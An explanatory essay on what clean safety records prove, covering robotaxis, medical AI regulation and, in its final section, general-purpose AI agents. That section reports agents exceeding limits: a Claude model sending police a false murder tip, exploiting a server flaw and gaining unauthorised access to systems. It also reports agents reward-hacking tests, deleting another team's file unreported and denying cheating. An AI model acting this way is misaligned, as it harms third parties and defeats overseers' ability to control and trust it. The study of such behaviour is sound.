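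Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident couldn't support the managers' estimate, because a Shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight would complete 24 flights 79 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, the flights ruled out only a risk above about 12 percent. Challenger also launched in much colder weather than any earlier flight, so even that bound didn't strictly apply.

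### What caution costs

No operational record can rule out new kinds of failure, so a regulator who requires proof that none will occur is in effect banning the system. Human drivers also meet situations that nobody prepared them for.

Keeping a good system off the road also does harm. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. At four million miles a week, stopping the whole fleet would lead to about 40 more serious crashes a year if passengers switched to human drivers. To justify a permanent halt, a regulator would have to expect the unseen failures to cause more harm than that. A one-day pause in one city needs far less justification, because it would add less than a tenth of a serious crash on average.

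Critics answer that average benefits don't excuse an operator from controlling particular dangers. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes the objection that a drug company can't avoid the rules on trials by arguing that cancer patients would die anyway, and finds both sides compelling. The two arguments conflict less when the precaution is narrow. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times only, so most of the service and its benefit could have continued. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so.

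### Precautions that don't depend on the record

A permit can set stricter limits for failures that could do more harm. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, model serious and minor accidents separately, with about 34 mph as the dividing line. Regulators have to weight each failure by the harm it could have caused, because even a heavy weight on deaths adds nothing to the score when the record contains none. In one of Austin's 19 recorded violations, a Waymo drove on while a student was crossing the street. The student was unharmed, but a sensible regulator would count this as far more serious than a scraped bumper.

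Scenario tests can include dangers that a fleet hasn't encountered, but Koopman objects that test tracks and simulations cover only what somebody has thought of. Liu and colleagues try to address this by combining set scenarios with simulated traffic in which dangerous behaviour is far more common than in real life. If the simulator makes a risky manoeuvre 1,000 times as common, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The method can reveal combinations that nobody planned, and it gives a crash rate without billions of simulated miles. That rate is still only as accurate as the traffic model, and it leaves out any hazard the simulator doesn't include, such as a blackout.

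Near misses happen on real streets, so they can reveal problems that no test designer imagined, but they help only if the problem is fixed before it causes a loss. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school-bus case on 22 September 2025, but the company took eight weeks to finish updating the fleet, which drove about 16 million miles in that time. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that a safety argument based on near misses must also address edge cases that affect many cars at once, because there may be no time to learn from the first case.

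The best protection against those failures is to limit how many cars one cause can reach. In the blackout example, the agents could handle the surge from a fleet of about 540 taxis if 30 percent of them encountered dark traffic lights. A regulator could cap the fleet at that size until the operator hires more agents or its cars need less help. Operators can also reduce exposure temporarily. According to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, Waymo paused all service in San Francisco ahead of the storms forecast for late November, after its cars had caused traffic backups in flooding the week before.

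Releasing updates to a few cars at a time limits harm in a similar way, though it also slows discovery. If Waymo had given the August release to only 5 percent of its fleet, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles a week. At the citation rate above, the first citation would have taken nearly 12 weeks on average. A small release therefore needs monitoring for the unwanted behaviour itself, rather than relying on police citations.

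Safety margins are the hardest precautions to defend after a good record, because they look unnecessary for as long as they work. The Shuttle shows the danger of using up a margin because nothing has gone wrong yet. But Waymo introduced its confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars, and the power cut showed that such a margin can become a hazard as a fleet grows.

Waymo can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic signals don't need to ask a human agent. This removes the queue of requests, but it replaces many separate human checks with one instruction, and a mistake in that instruction could affect every car at once. The 7,000 crossings in December are only modest support for the change. Even if none of them led to a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is one per 2,300 crossings, and human agents confirmed some of those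 crossings before the cars moved.

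## Following medical AI after authorisation

A year without reported failures is weaker evidence of safety for a diagnostic tool than for a robotaxi fleet, even if the tool has handled far more cases. A robotaxi crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, but when software that reads scans misses a tumour, the hospital records a normal result and the patient goes home reassured.

### Why errors stay out of the record

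Some missed diagnoses surface months or years later, when symptoms appear or the next routine scan shows the disease. Others never surface, because the patient moves away or dies of something else. Suppose a tool misses 15 of 60 cancers in its first year, and the hospital knows of only three of those misses when it reviews the tool. The hospital would calculate a detection rate of 94 percent (45 of 48), when the true rate is 75 percent (45 of 60).

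Complete follow-up would still leave a small sample. If a hospital screens 10,000 patients, 60 have cancer and the tool catches 54, its estimated sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) is 90 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 60) ≈ 0.076,

or about 8 percentage points either way. Only the 60 patients with cancer count here. The other 9,940 pin down the false alarm rate to within half a point, but they provide no evidence about missed cancers. Reducing the margin on sensitivity to 2 points would take about 860 cancers, and therefore about 144,000 patients. A manufacturer can get there by pooling hospitals, though a single hospital where the tool works badly could then disappear in the average.

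Clinicians also correct errors without recording them. If the tool misses six cancers and a radiologist spots four of them, only two patients go undiagnosed, and the record reflects the combined performance of the tool and the radiologist. Removing the radiologist because of that good record would triple the number of undiagnosed patients.

The human check can weaken too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 percent. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

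Acting on an alert changes the outcome that analysts later use to judge it. For example, an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent 20 of those cases, an analyst who counts only the patients who went into shock will conclude that 20 percent of the alerts were right, when 40 percent were. Alerts can also seem more accurate than they are if they prompt extra tests that find mild cases nobody would otherwise have diagnosed.

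### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, before outsiders had published much about its accuracy. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays.

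Epic's sepsis model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays. Only 12 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, and random guessing would score 0.5. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases. This last figure comes closest to measuring what the model added to ordinary care.

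The hospitals' daily experience would not have revealed this, because doctors found most of the sepsis themselves and staff on a busy ward have no reason to log an alert that never came. Finding it took a research team with access to every patient's chart, working backwards from the diagnoses.

Epic disputed the study's methods, but in 2022 it changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before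 the first order for a blood culture. Much of its apparent predictive power probably came from signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

The model also shows that performance can drift even when nobody changes the software. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent around the arrival of Covid-19. Some of those patients were sicker, so the extra alerts weren't all false, but there were so many that the Michigan hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

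Epic had sold the model without FDA review. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that US law exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision, provided among other things that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated time-critical sepsis alarms as medical devices, and it authorised its first AI sepsis tool in 2024. It has since loosened its guidance on decision support in some respects. If a tool falls outside the definition of a device, it has no FDA bar to meet, and nobody has to report its failures to the agency.

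### What US rules require

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorised AI devices in June 2026. Most were for radiology, cardiology or neurology, and most were in the middle risk class. Manufacturers of devices in that class usually submit a "510(k)" notification, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This comparison with an older device doesn't require the FDA to decide how many missed diagnoses are acceptable.

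After authorisation, the main duties concern harm and repairs. A manufacturer must report when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, generally within 30 days, and also when a malfunction could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but individual doctors and patients report voluntarily. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) mentions both these reporting rules and a second set, which covers corrections and removals. A software recall often means a patch, as it did in Waymo's recall over how its cars behaved around school buses, so the product may stay in the hospital.

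The system is designed for devices that stay much the same after the FDA has reviewed them. A significant change normally needs a new submission, which would be slow and expensive for software that developers retrain every few months. Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will assess them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

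A plan for a chest X-ray tool might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, on condition that sensitivity on a sealed test set stays at or above 90 percent and the false alarm rate doesn't rise. If a new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails or one that adds a new disease. The bar stays the same as the device changes, even if the device has a good record. The plan also avoids much of the argument about whether an update needs a fresh review, because the FDA and the manufacturer agree on the conditions before either knows the test result.

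### What counts of reports and recalls can show

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the FDA's public database of adverse events for AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports for 823 devices. A handful of products accounted for well over 90% of the reports, and most of the other devices had none.

The reports often don't show whether the AI was at fault. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports and found 108 that might involve the AI and another 148 with too little information to tell. *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events and traced 82 percent to problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7 percent involved mistakes in how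 people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to harm a patient.

Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 devices authorised by late 2024 accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which supports monitoring devices closely at first. However, many of the devices were only a few years old, so there had been less time for later recalls.

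These counts can't be converted into failure rates, because nobody reports how many patients each device has handled and many failures go unreported. In 1986, before the law required hospitals to report, the GAO found that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The share of AI device problems reported today is unknown, but if a device misses a finding and nobody notices, the miss won't be reported.

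The 3/n rule assumes that the record contains every failure. If only a proportion r of failures are reported, the upper bound rises to 3/(r × n). When 1 percent are reported, a record of 3,000 patients with no reports gives an upper bound of one serious error per ten patients instead of one per 1,000, so the clean record is almost no evidence of safety.

Under-reporting can also make a safer device look worse than a more dangerous one. If a tool makes 200 serious errors a year and hospitals report 1 percent of them, the regulator receives about two reports. If a better tool makes 20 and its hospitals report half, the regulator receives ten. A regulator who tightened the bar for the device with more reports would punish the hospitals that looked hardest for errors.

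### The FDA's question about real-world performance

The FDA acknowledged part of this problem in its *Request For Public Comment* (30 September 2025). Manufacturers mostly evaluate AI devices on past cases or fixed benchmarks, and the FDA noted that these methods "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Patients, equipment, clinical guidelines and users' habits all change. The agency asked which measures people use to detect such drift, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. It was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, interpreted the main concern behind the request as whether devices remain safe and effective throughout their life.

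Healthcare Dive reported disagreement among the more than 100 replies. AdvaMed, a device industry group, argued that existing quality rules provide robust surveillance and that duplicate requirements could undermine safety. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. The sepsis alerts during the pandemic are a good reason to doubt this, because locking a model removes one source of drift but the patients can still change.

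Hospitals agreed that someone should monitor the devices and wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association pointed out that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff for monitoring. But manufacturers rarely know which patients later turned out to have cancer, because that information is in hospital records, often at a different hospital from the one that used the device. If only manufacturers had to monitor the devices, they would measure what is easy to measure, such as how often the software runs and how many scans it flags.

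Patient advocates asked for different measures. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, noted that patients experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. A scheme that counts only deaths and serious injuries would miss nearly all of these effects.

### Accepting more uncertainty at launch

On 18 August 2026 the FDA went further and asked whether monitoring could make up for weaker premarket evidence. It raised the question in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about devices that use AI to write text or hold a conversation. These devices accept almost any input and may answer the same question differently each time, so no premarket test can cover everything they might do.

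The paper proposes first grading each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, which ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The manufacturer would then test the finished product on benchmarks and confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions.

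Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes shadow deployment, in which a device runs in a live clinic but its output doesn't affect care. This prevents an alert from changing the outcome used to judge it, and shows what the device would miss without a clinician's help. It can't show how clinicians will behave once they see the output.

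The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" by relying more on monitoring after launch. The manufacturer would face a lower standard of proof at launch and take on extra duties afterwards. Koopman and Wagner's positive trust balance involves a similar exchange, but under most of the schemes for driverless cars, an operator starts under strict conditions and earns looser ones.

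The law firm WSGR sets out the three kinds of monitoring in the paper.

| Method | What it involves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-benchmarking | Repeating tests against fixed thresholds, on a schedule and after events such as a model change | Situations the tests don't include |
| Sampled clinician review | Independent clinicians judging a sample of real inputs and outputs | Errors outside the sample, and errors that only a later diagnosis would reveal |
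| Drift detection | Checking for changes in patients, data or parts of the model | Errors that leave those measures unchanged |

Re-benchmarking offers a clear baseline. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the results from before launch could serve as the standard for judging later versions. But a test that a manufacturer repeats many times becomes easier to pass even if the device hasn't improved, unless an independent party keeps the questions secret. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold such test datasets.

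Drift detection works quickly when it tracks inputs, such as patients' ages or the type of scanner, but much more slowly when it tracks accuracy. A hospital with 15 cancers a quarter would expect one or two misses from a tool with 90 percent sensitivity, and three if sensitivity fell to 80 percent. At 80 percent, the tool would still have a 40 percent chance of missing two or fewer in a given quarter, so the hospital could easily take several quarters to notice the decline, even if every miss were discovered immediately.

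Clinician review comes closest to replacing the missing premarket evidence, but the smaller the share of cases reviewed, the more cases the system handles before that evidence is complete. A symptom-checking chatbot that has passed 300 test conversations without a serious error has an upper bound of 1 in 100 on its rate of serious errors. A stricter bar might have required 3,000 conversations and a bound of 1 in 1,000. If the chatbot then handles 10,000 conversations a week and clinicians review a random 100 of them, they will need 27 weeks without finding a serious error to make up the difference, and the chatbot will have handled 270,000 conversations by then.

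Reviewers would notice a bad chatbot sooner than that. But if they sample 1 percent of conversations, they see on average one in every 100 serious errors, so about 100 will have happened by the time they find the first, however often the chatbot makes them. With a 10 percent sample, about ten will have happened. If the chatbot starts with only 100 conversations a week and clinicians review them all, they should catch the first error when it happens, and the 27 weeks involve 2,700 patients. Weaker evidence at launch is much easier to defend if the release starts small and reviewers check a large share of conversations than if it starts at full scale with light monitoring.

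### Support for the trade

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for moving the burden of evidence from before launch to after it. Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for device makers and has a commercial interest in the answer. A premarket study tests one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch and before the company has any revenue. Monitoring follows the actual product and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics concludes that the change would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence.

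Both points are fair, though the extra evidence comes from patients who have already received the output. The argument is strongest for functions where a wrong answer does little harm and someone will soon notice it. It's much weaker for cancer detection, since monitoring can't quickly detect a missed cancer that takes two years to surface.

People outside the industry have also welcomed the attention to monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, which in her experience they don't always do. Her support for more monitoring doesn't imply support for requiring less evidence before authorisation.

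The FDA already runs a pilot, called TEMPO, that goes beyond the paper. MedTech Dive reports that it lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Doubts about enforcement and legal authority

A manufacturer that has to produce evidence before launch can't sell the device until it does. If the evidence is due after launch, the manufacturer has less incentive to finish the study and benefits from delay, because the regulator has to notice that a report is late or poor and then act against a product that hospitals have built into their work.

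*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after launch to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Its reviewers may have good reason to be cautious if they doubt that the promised data will arrive. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". Cruise's false report about its pedestrian crash shows the risk of relying on companies to report on themselves.

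It is also unclear whether the FDA could impose the new duties, a question the discussion paper expressly leaves open. Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit existing processes but the monitoring ideas may need new powers. The FDA can already order surveillance studies for some devices whose failure could cause serious harm, but that power is narrower than a standing duty on every generative device. Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs more authority to oversee AI devices after deployment. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, in an earlier round of comments, AdvaMed was satisfied with the existing powers while the American College of Radiology asked for updated pathways.

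The timing of the new powers matters more when the premarket bar is lowered than when it stays strict. If the FDA lowered its premarket requirements now and Congress never gave it the authority to enforce monitoring, patients would lose premarket protection without gaining the enforced monitoring meant to replace it. A cautious agency could make each authorisation conditional on duties it can already enforce, and keep the normal premarket bar where it lacks that power.

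Generative devices add another difficulty because many manufacturers build on another company's general-purpose model. That company may update the model without the manufacturer's request or knowledge. Hall Render doubts that change control plans can fully describe such changes in advance. Innolitics suggests rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced updates, and fixing the model version by contract. The FDA has also suggested voluntary, confidential files in which model developers would describe their models and commit to giving notice of updates, but developers would have little commercial reason to take part.

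The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* summarised them, including some from patients, healthcare providers and device firms (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants duties to rise gradually with risk, and warns that sharp category lines would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing the danger (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

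No guidance had followed by early December 2026. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects a wait of months or years, because the key guidance came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019. Until then, policy may develop case by case, as it did when the first change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. The health department says the FDA hasn't yet authorised any generative device, but Innolitics points to the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, in which a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the treatment. Whether UpDoc is a generative device may depend on which part counts as the device.

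### European surveillance duties

The European Union already requires the kind of planned follow-up that the FDA is asking about. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, every manufacturer must have a surveillance plan and actively collect data on how its device performs in use. Most diagnostic software falls into class IIa or higher, so its manufacturer must also write a periodic safety report and update it every one or two years, depending on the class.

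| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the device before sale | The FDA | For most diagnostic software, a notified body, which is an independent certifier |
| Routine follow-up | No general duty to measure accuracy in use | A surveillance plan for every device and periodic reports for most diagnostic software |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Usually 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed | 15 days, or ten for a death and two for a serious public health threat |
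| Minor incidents | Malfunctions that could cause serious harm if repeated | Any statistically significant rise in their frequency or severity |

The duty to report trends is the most useful of these for AI, because a rise in small errors can reveal drift before anyone suffers serious harm, but it depends on somebody noticing the errors. A manufacturer can also meet the duty to collect data with customer surveys and a literature search, which would not have uncovered the problems with Epic's sepsis model. Europe has no public counterpart to the FDA's database of individual reports, so outside researchers can't easily check how well the system works.

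The EU's AI Act would add a duty to monitor high-risk AI throughout its life, but this won't apply to medical devices before August 2027. Like the American change control plans, the Act lets providers make changes without a new assessment if they specified those changes in advance. The European Commission has also proposed making some periodic reports on medical devices less frequent. This would relax monitoring for whole classes of device, regardless of how any particular device had performed.

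### Fewer human readings in Swedish breast screening

In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden tested whether clinicians could safely do less checking. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard or to a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

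Lång and colleagues checked safety early, requiring the AI group to exceed three cancers found per 1,000 women before they drew broader conclusions. In 2023, they reported that the rate among the first 80,000 women was 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without it. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with AI.

The higher detection rate was not enough evidence on its own, because the extra cancers might have been harmless while dangerous ones were missed. The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. They had decided in advance to accept a rate with AI up to 20 percent higher than without it. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

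| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The result narrowly met the 20 percent limit but doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. The confidence interval is wide because even a trial of this size produced only 175 such cancers.

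The MASAI trial avoided most of the problems that make an ordinary operational record hard to interpret. Random assignment provided a comparison group, the follow-up gave missed cancers time to appear, and the trial directly tested the reduced level of human review. A hospital that used AI alongside two radiologists for ten years without apparent problems would have learned much less about how screening performs with AI and one radiologist.

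The trial supports using AI alongside a radiologist, but not letting it clear mammograms alone, because a radiologist still read every image. It also covered only one AI product in one country's screening programme. Programmes that adopt the system will lose their comparison group. They could keep one by assigning a random 5 percent of women to two radiologists, but a programme that screens 50,000 women a year would find only about 13 cancers a year in that group. Several programmes would have to pool their results for years to detect a decline in performance.

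## Judging the record of general-purpose AI agents

The Swedish researchers tested reduced human reading in a trial before asking screening programmes to rely on it. Companies that deploy general-purpose AI agents, which write code, use websites and act for their users, often reduce human checks without a similar trial. The calculations used for cars and medical devices still apply, but an agent's failures and exposure are harder to count, and its work changes faster.

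### What to count instead of miles

Miles of city driving are roughly comparable, but an agent's tasks can range from renaming a file to rebuilding a company's database. Its developer can count tasks, sessions, actions or completions (single model responses, and a long task may need hundreds), and the same record can look good or bad depending on which unit the developer chooses.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on safety documents from Anthropic, reports that the company's monitoring found one model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions. If a task takes 200 completions and failures are independent, up to 2 percent of tasks could include a failure. At a million tasks a day, that could affect up to 20,000 tasks daily.

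The most useful unit for measuring an agent's record is an opportunity to cause a particular harm. To judge how often an agent deletes files it shouldn't, a developer should count only the tasks in which it had permission to delete files, and exclude unrelated work such as summarizing documents, however much of it the agent has done.

Public collections of failures usually don't include the number of tasks the agents attempted. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of which its automatic classifier rates as severe. The reports are unverified, and without a task count they are mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

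### From 1,000 trials to a million tasks a day

If an agent completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is no more than 3 per 1,000. At that rate, an agent handling a million tasks a day could average up to 3,000 failures. The developer would need three million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the agent would average no more than one failure a day.

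A taxi operator has to buy more cars before it can expand, but a software company can release an agent to all its users at once. The agent would then handle 1,000 times as many tasks on its first day as in the whole test programme. In Bishop and colleagues' calculation for growing fleets, a clean record adds almost no confidence about performance over a stage that long. A developer can avoid this by starting with a few thousand tasks and checking the results before each expansion.

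*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an unusually public record without failures. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails trying to make a programmer's assistant reveal a secret file, and none succeeded. The upper bound on the leak rate is therefore one per 2,000 emails, or about one per 670 attackers.

Even these bounds are too optimistic. The assistant read emails in batches at first, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest, so the attempts weren't independent. After about 500 emails, it also noted that it was probably in a security exercise. Irarrázaval became less worried about this kind of attack, which seems reasonable for that model and setup but may not apply to an assistant that receives one clever attack among ordinary emails.

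### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test can reveal more if it measures how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that haven't happened yet. The same query can produce a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. The researchers call the chance of a bad answer the query's elicitation probability.

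1. Testers collect a sample of queries like those that users will send.
2. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, either by generating many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
3. They take the ten riskiest queries and fit a line showing how the probability rises as queries get rarer.
4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected after launch.

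If p is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that, for large n,

−ln(−ln p) = a + b × ln n,

where a and b come from the fitted line. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth riskiest has one of 1 in 10,000. The factor is then three quarters, which gives the following forecast.

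| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | 1 in 18 |

Someone who tested each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. According to the forecast, though, a million users' queries would probably include one that produces the bad answer about once in every 18 attempts.

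Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of settings, the figure was 72 percent. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they would encourage a developer to launch.

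They also tested whether instructions that give a model a role, such as health assistant, could lead it to choose options that increased its power or kept it running. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently on an open-ended task.

The main assumption is that test queries come from the same mix as real ones. This fails if attackers adapt to the model's refusals or users start giving an agent harder work. The line also depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, which would take a developer from 1,000 test queries to only one day of use at a million tasks a day.

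The method also takes a lot of agent time. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each, at 45 minutes a run, would take 75,000 hours. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this by no longer sampling queries that are clearly not among the riskiest. They also suggest repeating the forecast on real queries after launch, so that a developer could estimate how much longer the agent could run at low risk and detect some changes in use.

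### Failures nobody notices

All these methods assume that someone can recognise a failure. On 18 July 2026 a Claude model practising tasks on random webpages sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

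The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

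Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions, but not filling in and sending forms in general. Listing the permitted actions instead would have been safer.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This condition is sensible because it concerns whether failures get noticed, so a month with no reported failures can't satisfy it. Anthropic could test the monitoring by planting known failures. If it caught all of 300 planted cases, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below 1 percent for failures of those types.

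An agent's record can omit serious failures. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff found a fourth case, dating from January, among transcripts the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which was possible only because it had kept the logs, and found nothing else as serious.

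Estimates of cheating also depend on how thoroughly people look for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of one set of cybersecurity tasks. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs, and another group found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Kouremetis's team examined 1,518 attempts individually and found it in 37.1 percent of successes under ordinary instructions. The audits covered different models and used different denominators, so better detection doesn't explain all of the hundredfold range. NIST warned that its figures covered only what its tool detected and that the tool may have missed cases.

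Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for an audit. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that most wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on unreliable judges by building shortcuts into its tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes them. This gives a dependable count of how often agents take those shortcuts, but not any others.

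### Cheating rates depend on the test

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published rates of "reward hacking", or satisfying the check on a task without doing the task as intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it.

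Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

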